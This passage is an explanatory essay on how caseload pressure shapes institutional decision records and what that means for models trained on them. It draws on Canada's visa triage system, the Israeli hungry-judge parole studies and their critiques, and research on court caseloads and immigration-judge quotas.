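# Learning norms from the decision records of overloaded institutions

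## What are institutional decision records, and how does overload get into them?

Courts, welfare agencies, tax authorities and immigration departments decide large numbers of cases and store the results. An institution's decision record is the set of these stored cases, each with its known features and the decision an official made. Because the record pairs facts with decisions, it is well suited to machine learning, and public bodies now use models built from such records to predict outcomes, sort incoming cases and decide some of them. But officials seldom have as much time as they would like. Load, the amount of work a decision-maker faces relative to the time available, can change what officials decide, and the record includes those changed decisions along with the rest.

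### One file and what remains of it

In October 2020 Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, applied for a permit to study business administration at a college in Calgary. According to Canada's Federal Court (2022), she described in a letter two failed attempts to join the police, a job as a cashier and work in her mother's trading business. An uncle in Calgary had sworn to pay for the course and filed evidence of about $25,000 in cash and $90,000 in a registered investment account. On 16 December an officer at the Canadian consulate in Shanghai refused the application.

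The officer's entry in the department's case database is one paragraph long. It gives the decision, the date and a few features of the case: the applicant was single, had no dependents and little travel history, had an uncle in Canada, and relied on someone else's money. It also calls the study plan unreasonable without explaining why. The court noticed the missing explanation but did not object, because the law does not require visa officers to give full reasons. In support, the judge quoted an earlier ruling that cited the "enormous pressure on visa officers" to produce a large volume of decisions. The judge thought it arguable that Ocran's career did lead naturally to a business course, but a court reviewing a visa refusal may not reweigh the evidence, and the refusal stood.

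The entry doesn't record how many minutes the officer spent or how many files were waiting behind this one. The dates show that 58 days passed between application and decision, but elapsed time is a poor guide to how long the officer worked on the file. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a minister said that an officer spends half an hour or an hour on a permanent residence application, and that the file spends 90% or more of the wait in a queue. Estimates for visitor visas are much lower. In an older hearing, also on openparliament.ca, a member of parliament cited a former officer's testimony that each application took five minutes on average. An immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* points to internal figures of under two minutes for temporary resident applications.

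Working papers might fill some of the gap, but institutions tend not to keep them. Many officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) work in Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that shows them several applications on one screen. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, the tool passes the decision and any refusal reasons to the database, which keeps them. In the Ocran case, the government's lawyers asked the court to decide whether court files are deficient without the spreadsheets, which the department does not retain. The judge declined because the two sides did not disagree about it.

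### Copying decisions and learning what lies behind them

Such a record can be used in two different ways. One is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce the decisions in the record. Given a file like Ocran's, the model outputs the decision officers usually made on similar files. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained on court judgments are models of judges. By the same reasoning, a model trained on visa decisions is a model of visa officers working at the pace they kept when they made those decisions.

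In value learning, a system infers from people's behaviour or judgments what they want or think is right, so that it can act on that. Suppose a new clerk watches an overworked colleague skip the phone calls. The clerk could imitate the colleague and skip them too, or could work out that the colleague would have phoned if there had been time. Value learning is like the second response, because it treats behaviour as evidence of a standard that the behaviour only partly meets.

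That standard is the intended norm, the one the institution means to apply to a case. As a workable first definition, it is the standard the institution would apply if it had enough time and staff. Merit is how strongly the facts of a case support a decision under the rules that govern it. A constraint artifact is a pattern in the record that comes from limits of time, staff or money. It would disappear if those limits were lifted, for example by hiring more officers.

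Ocran's file shows how the test works and where it is hard to apply. Canadian regulations require an officer to be satisfied that a student will leave at the end of the stay, so a lack of property or a job at home counts against an applicant however much time the officer has. If an officer instead refused because nobody had time to ask whether the uncle could draw on the investment account, more staff might well change that. But Ocran argued that the officer should have raised the doubts about money, and the court answered that officers generally have no such duty, because applicants must prove their own case. It is therefore unclear whether refusing without asking is a shortcut or the rule. People disagree about what counts as the intended norm, and some hold that priorities set under scarcity are norms in their own right.

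### Four routes from load to record

A hypothetical office receives 100 applications, whose merit ranges from 1 to 100. With enough time, it would approve every application above 50, but it then loses half its staff.

**Overload can shift the threshold for a decision.** The office may start to approve only cases that score above 60 if approvals take more work, or everything above 40 if refusals do. Visa refusals, for instance, need reasons, but Chinook's refusal-note generator makes them quicker to write. In a quiet month, a child protection office may investigate a report that it would close and file unread in a busy one.

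**Officials may use a quicker procedure or a default outcome.** The line stays at 50, but officials look less closely and give the standard answer to any case whose merit would emerge only on inquiry. For example, an officer refuses an application that lacks a bank statement instead of writing to ask for it. Such shortcuts can also make the recorded reasons less accurate. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* quotes Chinook's instruction to officers to write an individual note if the generated one does not match their reasons. If a hurried officer skips that step, the reasons in the database are not quite the officer's own.

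**Selection.** The office may decide only 50 of its 100 cases, leaving no decisions to learn from in the other half. Triage, the sorting of cases to decide which get attention first or at all, does this openly. For example, if a tax authority short of auditors checks simple returns and leaves complicated ones alone, its record contains almost no decisions on the complicated ones. Models can also do the selecting. A Government of Canada assessment describes a model, trained on employment insurance records, that is meant to predict how recalculations of old claims would turn out. The predictions are meant to help cut a backlog by directing officers to the cases with a significant impact.

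Overload can cause **inconsistency between like cases**, even if the line stays at 50 on average, because officials with a few minutes per file can judge merit only roughly. For example, two officers might skim near-identical files. One notices the steady job and approves, while the other notices the thin travel history and refuses.

These routes can operate together, and some are harder to detect than others. Inconsistency is visible in any record with enough similar files, although officers who disagree about the rule would produce the same variation. A shifted threshold is harder to detect, because an office that is uniformly strict under pressure looks like an office with a strict rule, and selection may leave no evidence in the record.

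Overload doesn't have to change decisions at all. An office can keep deciding cases as it did before and let people wait longer, so the overload shows only in the dates on its records. Whether real institutions respond by making people wait, examining cases less carefully or changing the threshold for a decision is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a court and a tax authority.

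### Canada's visa triage system

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) already turns past decisions into rules for new ones, and it began doing so because of load. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* recounts that in 2017 senior managers approved a proposal to have models generate "if-then" rules to help manage a rise in temporary resident visa volumes. Early IRCC slides explain that traditional ways of handling the pressure were no longer enough, and describe a model trained to recognise the key factors in officers' decisions on visitor applications. At least some of the decisions available for that training presumably came from the same period of growing volumes. The department says this kind of automation has since assessed more than 7 million applications.

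The first models, in 2018, handled online visitor visa applications from China and India. A third model has covered all other countries since January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists rules from both officers and machine learning for overseas visitor visas, visitor records (which let people already in Canada stay longer) and the sponsorship of spouses and partners. Officers alone write the rules for study permits and several kinds of work permit. Today, officers' rules alone would therefore sort an application like Ocran's, while a tourist's would also be sorted by rules that software found in old files.

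How does software find a rule in old files? In the plainest account on IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool scans a large number of reviewed applications to determine how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. Meurrens Law, paraphrasing released government documents, gives the steps for the China model:

1. Analysts choose the fields in past applications that are relevant and reliable enough to use, and attach the outcome of each case.
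2. The software splits the applications again and again by one characteristic at a time. The result is a decision tree, whose end points each describe a type of applicant.
3. Where a combination of characteristics leads to the same outcome consistently enough to pass a set confidence threshold, the combination becomes a rule.

Officers in Beijing wrote a separate set of rules that applied before these. The software fits the officer's approval or refusal, not whether the visitor went home on time, which is what the officer was trying to judge.

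*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds detail from the department's impact assessment and from a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. Refusals were a relatively small class in the data, so the modellers used under-sampling, which usually means leaving out part of the larger class. The reviewers endorsed retraining every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because people can read and explain them.

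The visitor visa tool sorts applications by complexity so that they reach suitable officers, and it approves the eligibility of routine ones. An officer still checks admissibility (security and criminality), makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. Files that the tool does not approve go to an officer for full review. IRCC states repeatedly that its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal, and it trains officers not to treat a missing automatic approval as a reason to refuse. According to the impact assessment, as Das and colleagues report it, officers see neither the triage rules nor the system's analysis. This seems slightly inconsistent with IRCC's description of Chinook, which says that Chinook displays notes from automated tools.

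The department has lawyers check the rules against the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, policy experts check them against government standards for automated decisions, and migration officers check them against the requirements of the programme, while data analysts check that the grouping is sensible. IRCC's *Using technology responsibly* also lists reviews for bias, tests before launch and regular monitoring afterwards. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a certain percentage of the applications that the system would approve go to full human review instead, as a feedback loop.

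These checks are serious, but most of them aren't designed to detect the effects of overload. The department wants the tools' results to be consistent with those of applications that get a full human review. Comparing the two will reveal a rule that departs from what officers do, but not a habit that the rule and the officers share. A reviewing officer with an hour might reverse approvals that earlier officers gave in haste, but one with two minutes would probably confirm them. The feedback loop also samples only from approvals, so it gives officers no chance to reconsider the kinds of applicant that overloaded officers used to refuse.

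IRCC can fairly reply that a tool that can only approve applications cannot pass on an unjust refusal. If hurried officers were too strict with some type of applicant, no approval rule forms for that type and an officer decides, as before. Those applicants miss out on faster processing, and the loss may be considerable, since the department's 2022 figure is that the system lets it assess the eligibility of routine files 87% faster. But if officers were too lenient with a group because nobody had time to check, the software would find a dependable pattern of approval and could turn it into a rule. Past approvals can also affect new applications more directly, because the department lists certain people it approved for a visit in the past ten years as an example of simple cases.

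Public criticism of the system has focused on prejudice. Bellissimo Law Group, in a brief to Parliament, called it troubling that the technology uses data from decisions that may be racially biased. The researcher Petra Molnar made a similar objection in Daily Hive after the department said that its tools "spot patterns in past decisions". Overload is a separate problem, and it would remain even if every officer were fair, because an officer with two minutes still has to leave something out.

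Visa files are only one such source. Researchers have also trained models on asylum decisions, and the same doubt applies to any archive that busy people produced. Some of its patterns reflect the aims of the law or the institution, while others arose because it was late in the month and the queue was long. A model fitted to the decisions learns both kinds because both improve its predictions, so its ability to reproduce the record doesn't show which patterns anyone valued.

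## Do judges decide differently when they are tired or hungry?

The best-known evidence that working conditions change official decisions comes from two Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reports that judges approved about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. Approvals returned to about 65% after the judge stopped to eat. People now call this the hungry judge effect.

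The authors cautiously suggested that the cause was mental depletion, the idea that making one decision after another uses up mental resources and pushes people towards easier options. Decision fatigue is a broader term for any harm that earlier decisions do to later ones. Fatigue is one way a heavy workload could affect decisions, but it comes and goes within a day, while a backlog or a quota affects every case. Other researchers have since disputed both the size of the effect and its cause.

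### The parole study

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days on two parole boards, which handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, decided about 23 cases a day, and spent about six minutes on each case. Most prisoners asked for parole, and about a fifth asked for something smaller, such as the removal of a tracking device. A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions, and the judge chose when to take each break.

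The researchers compared cases by their position in the session, adjusting for the gravity of the crime, previous imprisonments, time served, the existence of a rehabilitation plan, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and each judge's general leniency. Approval still became less likely as the session went on, and all eight judges approved more often at the start of a session than at the end. The researchers also checked whether judges refused everyone after reaching a daily quota of approvals, but a judge who had approved many requests so far that day was more likely to approve the next one.

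"Extraneous factors in judicial decisions" suggests that tired judges refuse because refusal takes less work and leaves the prisoner where he or she already is. Approvals took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2, and the written verdicts averaged 90 words for approvals and 47 for refusals. But the study had no measure of the judges' mood or mental state, and it could not separate the effect of food from the effect of rest. The boards seem not to have noticed a pattern, since 15 of the 16 members surveyed thought that the order of cases made no difference.

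Judges rejected 64.2% of requests, but that figure includes postponements, which made up 48.4% of the rejections. Judges approved about 36% of requests, finally rejected about 33%, and postponed the remaining 31% for a review that came about a month later on average. The study counted postponements as choices of the status quo because they keep the prisoner inside for longer. But a postponement is still a different decision from a refusal, and a judge may have good reasons to wait.

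The drop to almost zero also depends on a small number of cases. Few sessions were long enough to have a twelfth or thirteenth case, so the graph leaves out the last 5% of the data from each session. According to the supporting information, a graph of only 80% of the cases would show a drop of around 45 points instead of 65, which would still be a very large effect.

### Which prisoners go last?

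The comparison is valid only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merit. Danziger and colleagues argued that the two were unrelated. A case's position depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings or learn when the judge had taken a break.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in a letter to the same journal later that year. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session, according to Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). These prisoners are less likely to get parole, so approvals would fall towards the end of a session even if judges never tired. They also argued that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, that some lawyers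 had several clients on the same day, and that postponements are not rejections.

In their reply, the original authors added legal representation to their data and reran every analysis. Case order and the meal break still predicted the rulings, with or without postponements. On the five days for which the authors knew each prisoner's prison, inmates of the same prison appeared both before and after a break. Lawyers with two or three clients on one day were too rare to produce the peaks after meals.

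This is good evidence that the lack of a lawyer in some cases does not explain the whole pattern, but it is less clear how much it does explain. Glöckner points out that the reply does not give the size of the effect after the correction, and thinks the size probably changed.

### A judge who likes to finish on time

Glöckner's own, less obvious objection uses a simulated judge who never tires or makes a mistake, but avoids starting a long case just before a break. The simulation ran 10,000 cases in random order. As in the real data, 36% ended in approval, and approvals took longer on average. Each session could last up to an hour. If the next case would run past the hour, the judge took a break and opened the next session with that case.

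With 15 minutes left in the session, almost any case fits in the remaining time. With five minutes left, 46% of the refusals still fit, but only 12% of the approvals do. Refusals are also more common overall, so approvals make up only about 13% of the cases that the judge can still start. Short refusals therefore fill the end of the session, and the long case that did not fit, more often an approval, is heard first in the next session. The simulated approval rate began at about 45% and fell steeply, even though every ruling was correct.

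This judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues report that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner replies that a rough cue would be enough, such as the amount of paper or the presence of a lawyer. In a second simulation, the judge had no foresight and stopped once a case had run over the limit, and the drop disappeared. It returned, at roughly 15 points, when Glöckner made neighbouring rulings slightly similar and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done. The case that runs over the limit tends to be long, so leaving it out removes more approvals than refusals.

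Glöckner concludes that time management could account for a drop in approvals of between 15 and 45 points, depending on how much judges can foresee. It can't easily explain why approvals were so high at the start of the day, or why they also fell as more minutes passed. To the extent that this explanation is right, limited time changed when judges took breaks but not how they ruled.

### Is the effect too large to be fatigue?

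Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard deviations (a *d* of 1.96). Lakens (2017), in *impossibly hungry judges*, compares this with the difference in height between young men and young women in the Netherlands, about 13 centimetres. Lakens argues that if hunger affected people's minds that strongly, nobody would need a study to discover it. Schools would not teach and surgeons would not operate before lunch, and driving at that hour would be illegal.

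Lakens also searched a large review of social psychology findings for effects of similar size. The few that came close were nearly true by definition, such as the finding that psychological ratings are reliable. Laboratory evidence for mental depletion is also weak. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, which found a *d* of 0.04, not significantly different from zero.

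Lakens would dismiss the parole finding unless someone can explain how the effect could be so large. That seems right if hunger or fatigue is proposed as the sole cause, but it is a less persuasive reason to ignore the data, because scheduling is not a psychological effect and could be as large as the court's routine makes it. A small fatigue effect could also exist alongside a large scheduling effect. Glöckner allows that real exhaustion may be stronger than any produced in a laboratory.

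### Later and larger studies

Two later studies give more believable estimates. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) uses newly collected files from the same Israeli parole setting, and two members of the team had worked on the 2011 study. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) studies arraignments in a large American city. At an arraignment, the first hearing after arrest, the judge either releases the defendant without conditions or, in most other cases, sets bail.

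| Study | Setting | Rulings | Change within a session | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues | Israeli parole boards | 1,112 | Approval falls from 65% to near zero | 1.96 |
| Meier and colleagues | Israeli parole board, new data | 804 | Approval falls from 60% to around 30% | 0.7 |
| Shroff and Vamvourellis | Arraignments in a US city | 96,318 | Release falls 6 points before meals and stays level after them | 0.1 |

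The last two values of *d* come from applying Glöckner's conversion to the later results, using an average release rate of 58% for the arraignments.

In the new parole data, the chance of approval fell by about 1.4 percentage points with each additional case after the judge's last break, after adjusting for the facts in the file. The median position in a session was four or five for every judge, so a typical prisoner's chance was four to six points lower than that of the first prisoner in the session. The chance for someone in eleventh place would have been about 14 points lower. Meier and colleagues suggest that the drop in the 2011 study was larger partly because that study left out the last 5% of cases.

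The researchers also tested the critics' explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that later prisoners had lawyers less often, and prisoners with lawyers were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. But approval declined with position both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. Eleven other characteristics showed no clear relation to position. The first cases of a session took no longer than the last, whereas they should have taken longer if judges were saving long cases for after the break, as in Glöckner's simulation. The decline also remained when the researchers dropped the final five minutes of every session.

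This is the strongest support for the original finding so far, though it is not fully independent because the two studies share authors and a setting. They also differ on how the order of cases arose. The 2011 paper attributes it to when lawyers arrived, while officials in the later paper say that the prison service set it at random, with some disruption from late vans and traffic. A truly random order would not put prisoners without lawyers towards the end, so something other than chance must have influenced it.

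The same data provide some evidence on whether the late refusals were mistakes. A prisoner's chance of later returning to prison rose by about one percentage point for each place further back in the session. Meier and colleagues infer that early release reduces reoffending. If so, the extra refusals at the end of a session did not protect the public in the long run.

The American study is much larger, and its results are weaker. In the raw figures, release rates fell by almost 20 points between 9 and 11 in the morning, which looks a little like the Israeli graph. Most of that fall reflected changes in the mix of cases over the day, such as the share of felonies and the type of defence lawyer. After adjusting for these and other differences, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimate that release rates fell by about 6 points between 10am and 1pm, and by about the same amount between 6pm and 9:15pm.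 In the sessions after lunch and dinner, release rates hardly changed.

Judges also released defendants at almost the same rate in the half hours before and after lunch. The difference was half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 3. The courts scheduled these breaks in advance and judges did not usually see the details of upcoming cases, so this comparison is harder to fault than the one in Israel. However, the data come from a single court system, and judges sometimes worked through dinner.

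In a smaller American study, Torres and Williams (2022) analysed 284 bail decisions in New Jersey. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis's summary, fatigue seemed to affect the amount of bail and how much judges engaged with defendants, but there was no sign that it affected how often judges departed from the prosecutor's recommendation.

### Why the easy outcome matters more than mood

Tired or hungry judges may rule more harshly because they are in a bad mood. Meier and colleagues cite studies in which judges ruled more harshly on hot days, after too little sleep, and after their college football team had lost. This explanation and the default explanation both predict more refusals in parole hearings, because refusal is both the harsh outcome and the easy one, so we can't use parole records to distinguish between them.

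Medical decisions are a better test. As the working day goes on, clinicians order fewer cancer screenings and prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics, according to two studies that Shroff and Vamvourellis cite. They might be choosing whatever takes less effort, since leaving out a screening saves a conversation, and writing a prescription may be quicker than explaining to a patient why it would not help. A bad mood does not obviously explain both changes. If effort is the explanation, the direction of a fatigue effect depends on which outcome takes the least effort in that office.

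Some decisions even become more lenient as judges work through a series of cases. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues argue that such effects can appear when fatigue is unlikely. The judges they studied decided asylum claims, at most five a day according to Meier and colleagues, and were more likely to grant asylum to later applicants. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers want to be consistent, or at least to look consistent. They may therefore drift towards favouring the side that is more likely to have a decision scrutinised, so that inconsistencies don't come to light. A trend over the course of a day therefore does not prove that anyone was tired.

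There is also evidence against the idea that tired judges fall back on the default. Shroff and Vamvourellis found no trend in 39,157 arraignments towards judges agreeing with prosecutors more often as a session went on, which they should do if tired judges take the easy option. This may not be a fair test, because judges released the defendant in more than 40% of the cases where the prosecutor had asked for bail, so the prosecutor's request was not much of a default. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) offer evidence that is harder to dismiss. They reanalysed the original parole data and reproduced the main pattern, but found that it did not entirely fit their formal model of judges who fall back on the status quo.

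On this evidence, a long run of decisions probably lowers approval rates where refusal is the easier outcome. The drop is about 5 percentage points for a typical case and may reach 15 at the end of a long parole session. There is no effect in some courts and at some times of day. The idea that a meal makes judges more likely to approve again has little support outside the Israeli data.

Knowing which outcome was quickest to produce is therefore more useful to anyone using a decision record than knowing when the officials ate. Tired officials might refuse more applications in a visa office with ready-made refusal notes, but approve more in a benefits office where only a refusal needs a long letter.

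The hungry-judge finding has also been used to argue for algorithms in court, because software does not get tired. Konstantin Chatziathanasiou warned against this reasoning in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022), an article in the *German Law Journal*. The effect is too uncertain to justify such a change. Even if it were as large as it first seemed, a model trained on the boards' rulings would learn from the refusals at the end of each session as well as the decisions at the start. Meier and colleagues mention a simpler remedy, making judges take breaks, although the American results give little reason to expect breaks to change much there.

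## How do caseloads and completion quotas change court decisions?

To measure how caseload affects rulings, researchers look for natural experiments, which are events that change the caseload of some judges but not others for reasons unrelated to their cases. Comparing morning rulings with afternoon ones will not reveal the effect, because a heavy caseload affects both. Comparing busy courts with quiet ones isn't much better, because the busy courts may also receive different kinds of cases.

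Natural experiments in Israel and the United States suggest that caseload changes who wins. Judges with less time may look into each case less thoroughly or defer more to whoever decided it before them. Completion quotas, which require a judge to finish a set number of cases each year, also give the judge a personal reason to prefer outcomes that close a case quickly.

### Israeli judges with more time

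In 2012 the Israeli authorities began a trial of evening court hearings. They appointed six senior registrars, who have full judicial powers in small civil cases, to two of the country's six magistrates' court districts. They chose the Central and Jerusalem districts because the main courthouses there were in convenient parts of large cities, with shops, parking and security guards nearby. The registrars took on newly filed cases, and the civil caseload of each judge in the two districts fell by about 14%.

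Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, used the trial to find out what judges do with extra time. Beenstock and Haitovsky (2004) had found that Israeli judges completed more cases when more cases arrived, which suggests that judges with fewer cases might work less rather than spend the extra time on their cases.

The researchers drew a random sample of 2,085 small claims that courts closed in 2011 or 2014, before and after the change. Law students read each file and coded what happened. The researchers excluded claims that the new registrars decided, so the results describe how the other judges behaved once they had fewer cases.

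| Outcome | Two districts with extra staff, 2011 to 2014 | Other four districts, 2011 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 20% to 42% | 21% to 21% |
| Summary judgment (a quick ruling without a full examination) | 16% to 8% | 7% to 7% |
| Settled | 38% to 30% | 48% to 49% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% to 67% | 58% to 56% |
| Plaintiff won in full | 9% to 26% | 11% to 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% to 47% | 34% to 36% |

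We can estimate the effect of the lighter load by subtracting the change in the other four districts from the change in the two with extra staff. The rate of full wins rose by 17 percentage points in those two and fell by one point in the other four, so the estimate is 18 points. Engel and Weinshall write that plaintiffs were at least 18% more likely to win in full, but the figure is in percentage points, and in relative terms full wins almost tripled.

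Judges in the two districts also wrote longer judgments, with the average growing from 1.4 pages to 2.5. But cases did not finish sooner, and plaintiffs were not significantly more likely to win at least something. The extra time seems mainly to have turned compromises and partial awards into full victories.

### How far to trust the Israeli result

Several features of the trial support a causal interpretation. Officials did not choose the districts for their performance, and the courts assigned small claims to judges at random within periodic rotations. Plaintiffs are private individuals, usually without lawyers, who are unlikely to pick a court strategically, and there was no sign that they filed more claims in response. Judges also believed that the trial was about evening sittings, so they had no reason to try to make their work look careful.

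A change of judges doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers compared each judge's later cases with their earlier ones, the estimated rise in full wins was even larger, at about 37 points.

The main weakness is that only two districts received the extra staff. If something else had changed in both between 2011 and 2014, such as local instructions on how to handle small claims, the data would look much the same. Some individual findings are also fragile. The increase in witnesses was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of the cases. The fall in settlements disappeared in a test that allowed for similarities among judges in the same district.

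The effect is also surprisingly large. A 14% cut in caseload gives a judge about 16% more time per case, which seems too little to double the share of claims decided on the merits. Lakens's objection to the parole study, that the effect is too large for its supposed cause, partly applies here. One possible explanation is that a proper examination takes a fixed block of time, so a little extra time could make it possible in many more cases. Engel and Weinshall suggest that the trial may have come when judges badly wanted to do their job better, and that further cuts might achieve less.

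It is also unclear whether the later judgments were more accurate. Only two of the sampled cases went to appeal, so there is almost no outside check. Plaintiffs have to prove their claims, and a hurried judge may miss a good claim because establishing it takes work. But Engel and Weinshall also offer other explanations. Busy judges might prefer to leave things as they are, fear that generous rulings will attract more lawsuits, or split the difference in the hope that neither side will appeal.

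The 2014 judgments are probably closer to the intended norm because the judges had more time. A model trained only on the 2011 judgments would learn that full wins are rare. Its training data would not show that full wins became much more common when judges had slightly fewer cases.

### American appeals courts under a flood of cases

A busy appeals court can save time by upholding the decision it is reviewing. Legal rules called standards of review set how much the court should defer to a trial judge, but some American judges have long suspected that in practice the amount depends on workload. One of them, Ruggero Aldisert, warned that courts may affirm some cases because a reversal requires a time-consuming, researched opinion.

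An effort to clear a backlog of US immigration appeals made it possible to test this suspicion. In February 2002 the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, promised to deal quickly with some 56,000 cases waiting at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the part of the Justice Department that reviews immigration judges' decisions. The Board began to let single members uphold most decisions without giving reasons, and it roughly doubled its output. Many more of the people who lost there then took their cases to the federal appeals courts.

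About three-quarters of these cases arose in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. The number of cases reaching each court rose by more than 40%. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) examined what happened to the two courts' civil appeals, on subjects such as contracts, civil rights and copyright. Huang left out criminal and prisoner appeals because recent changes in the law had affected them.

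Before the surge in immigration cases, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth Circuit about 13%, counting partial reversals and cases sent back to the trial court. Three years into the surge, the rate in each court was about four percentage points lower than when the surge began to affect the courts. Rates in the other nine regional circuits stayed roughly level. If this estimate is right, about four in every hundred civil appellants in the two courts lost because of the surge.

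The immigration cases went straight from the Board to the appeals courts, so they could not have crowded the trial courts and changed the quality of the civil decisions under appeal. The number of civil appeals followed the same smooth trend as elsewhere, so there was no sudden change in who was appealing. The fall in reversals also remained when Huang looked only at cases between private parties with lawyers.

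The Second Circuit had a similar crisis a few years earlier, between 1996 and 1998, when retirements and a death left five of its 13 judgeships vacant and the Senate delayed new appointments. Reversals fell as the vacancies grew and recovered once four new judges arrived. The departures and the appointments both increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, so politics is unlikely to explain why reversals fell and then rose.

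Huang could not tell how the extra load produced the change. The data do not identify individual judges, and law clerks and staff lawyers handle much of a court's work. The court may have heard less oral argument, or become stricter about points that a lawyer had failed to raise at trial.

Huang calls the resulting differences between courts "silent splits". Two courts can quote the same standard of review while one applies it more leniently because it is busier. The difference would be hard to detect from the wording of opinions. A model trained on opinions from before and during the surge would be given the same legal phrases followed by different results.

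The extra affirmances were not necessarily mistakes. One reason to trust an appeals court over a trial judge is that it has more time to think, and without that time it may be no more likely to be right than the trial judge. Huang therefore warns that forcing an overloaded court to reverse more often could introduce errors. Deference may have been a sensible response to the surge and still be a constraint artifact, because the court would have reversed more often with a lighter load.

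### What later tests add

*Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026) repeats Huang's analysis with the same administrative data and gets the same estimates. This confirms the calculations but doesn't add independent evidence from a new event.

Howell also tried CourtListener, a free database that contains nearly all published federal appeals opinions but far fewer unpublished ones. The number of civil reversals it showed for the Second Circuit stayed flat through both the vacancies and the surge. Howell attributes this to gaps in the database. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse than when they affirm, so published opinions are a poor sample of all decisions. Someone who relied on CourtListener would conclude that overload had made no difference.

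Howell's main study looks at the opposite kind of change, in which state legislatures added judges to appeals courts. It covers more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state courts between 1970 and 2024. Each new judgeship was associated with a higher reversal rate, by 0.5 percentage points in the paper's text and 0.3 in its results table. Neither increase is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.5-point estimate runs from a decrease of 0.3 points to an increase of 1.3.

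This is weak evidence against Huang's result. Only four of the courts gained four or more judges at once, and the software that sorted opinions into wins and losses gave a different answer from a human reader about 14% of the time. New judges may also decide differently from the old ones for reasons unrelated to workload. Huang's result therefore remains the better evidence, although it comes from two courts in unusual circumstances.

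Research on criminal courts provides some further support. According to Engel and Weinshall's review, Best and Tiede (2015) found that federal judges with heavy caseloads were less likely to give sentences below the guidelines, even when a case might have warranted one. Following the guidelines saves time, much as affirming does. But a study of Pennsylvania courts found no significant relationship between caseload and sentences.

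### Seven hundred cases a year

US immigration judges decide whether noncitizens must leave the country. Unlike federal judges, they work for the Justice Department and do not have life tenure. Their backlog grew from under 200,000 cases in 2008 to well over 400,000 in 2015, and in 2017 a government watchdog recommended setting goals for completing cases.

In October 2018 the Trump administration introduced a much stricter version of this idea. Each judge had to complete at least 700 cases a year, or nearly three every working day, and have no more than 15% of their decisions overturned by higher authorities. Judges who missed these targets would get a poor performance rating, which could keep them from being promoted or get them fired.

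*How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, by Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues, examines two kinds of removal order. A judge can order removal in absentia when someone misses a hearing, which closes the case without considering that person's claim to stay. A judge orders removal on the merits after deciding the claim. The data ran from January 2012 to March 2020 and covered 335 judges who heard cases in both the year before the quota and the year after.

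In the raw figures, the share of hearings that ended with an in absentia order rose from 13.4% in the year before the quota to 18.3% in the year after. Among people not in detention, removal orders on the merits rose from 30.7% of cases to 38.8%.

But the cases had changed too, so the researchers used exact matching. For each decision after the quota, they looked for earlier decisions by the same judge in the same place. The cases also had to share the same recorded features, including nationality, language, and whether the person had a lawyer, was in custody, or had applied for asylum. For example, they would compare a judge's 2019 ruling on an asylum seeker without a lawyer only with that judge's earlier rulings on similar asylum seekers without lawyers.

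After matching, the increase was about one percentage point for in absentia orders and 2.2 points for orders on the merits. Blasingame and colleagues calculate that this meant about 5,000 more in absentia orders and nearly 7,000 more orders on the merits in the first year.

The matched increases are less than a third of the raw ones, so most of the rise in removals seems to reflect a change in the mix of cases. But matching could hide part of the quota's effect. For instance, if faster scheduling left fewer people with time to find a lawyer, comparing only people without lawyers would leave out the effect of not having one.

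A larger problem is that the quota applied to all immigration judges at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Another change in immigration policy that autumn could have had a similar effect. When the researchers tested false starting dates, the real date consistently gave the largest effects. The increase also appeared when they compared only the two months before the quota with the two months after. These results make a gradual trend an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out another event in October 2018.

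### Which judges changed most?

Judges responded differently to the same quota. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance of a removal order, estimated after matching.

| Group of judges | In absentia | On the merits |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Democrats | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| Republicans | No clear change | No clear change |
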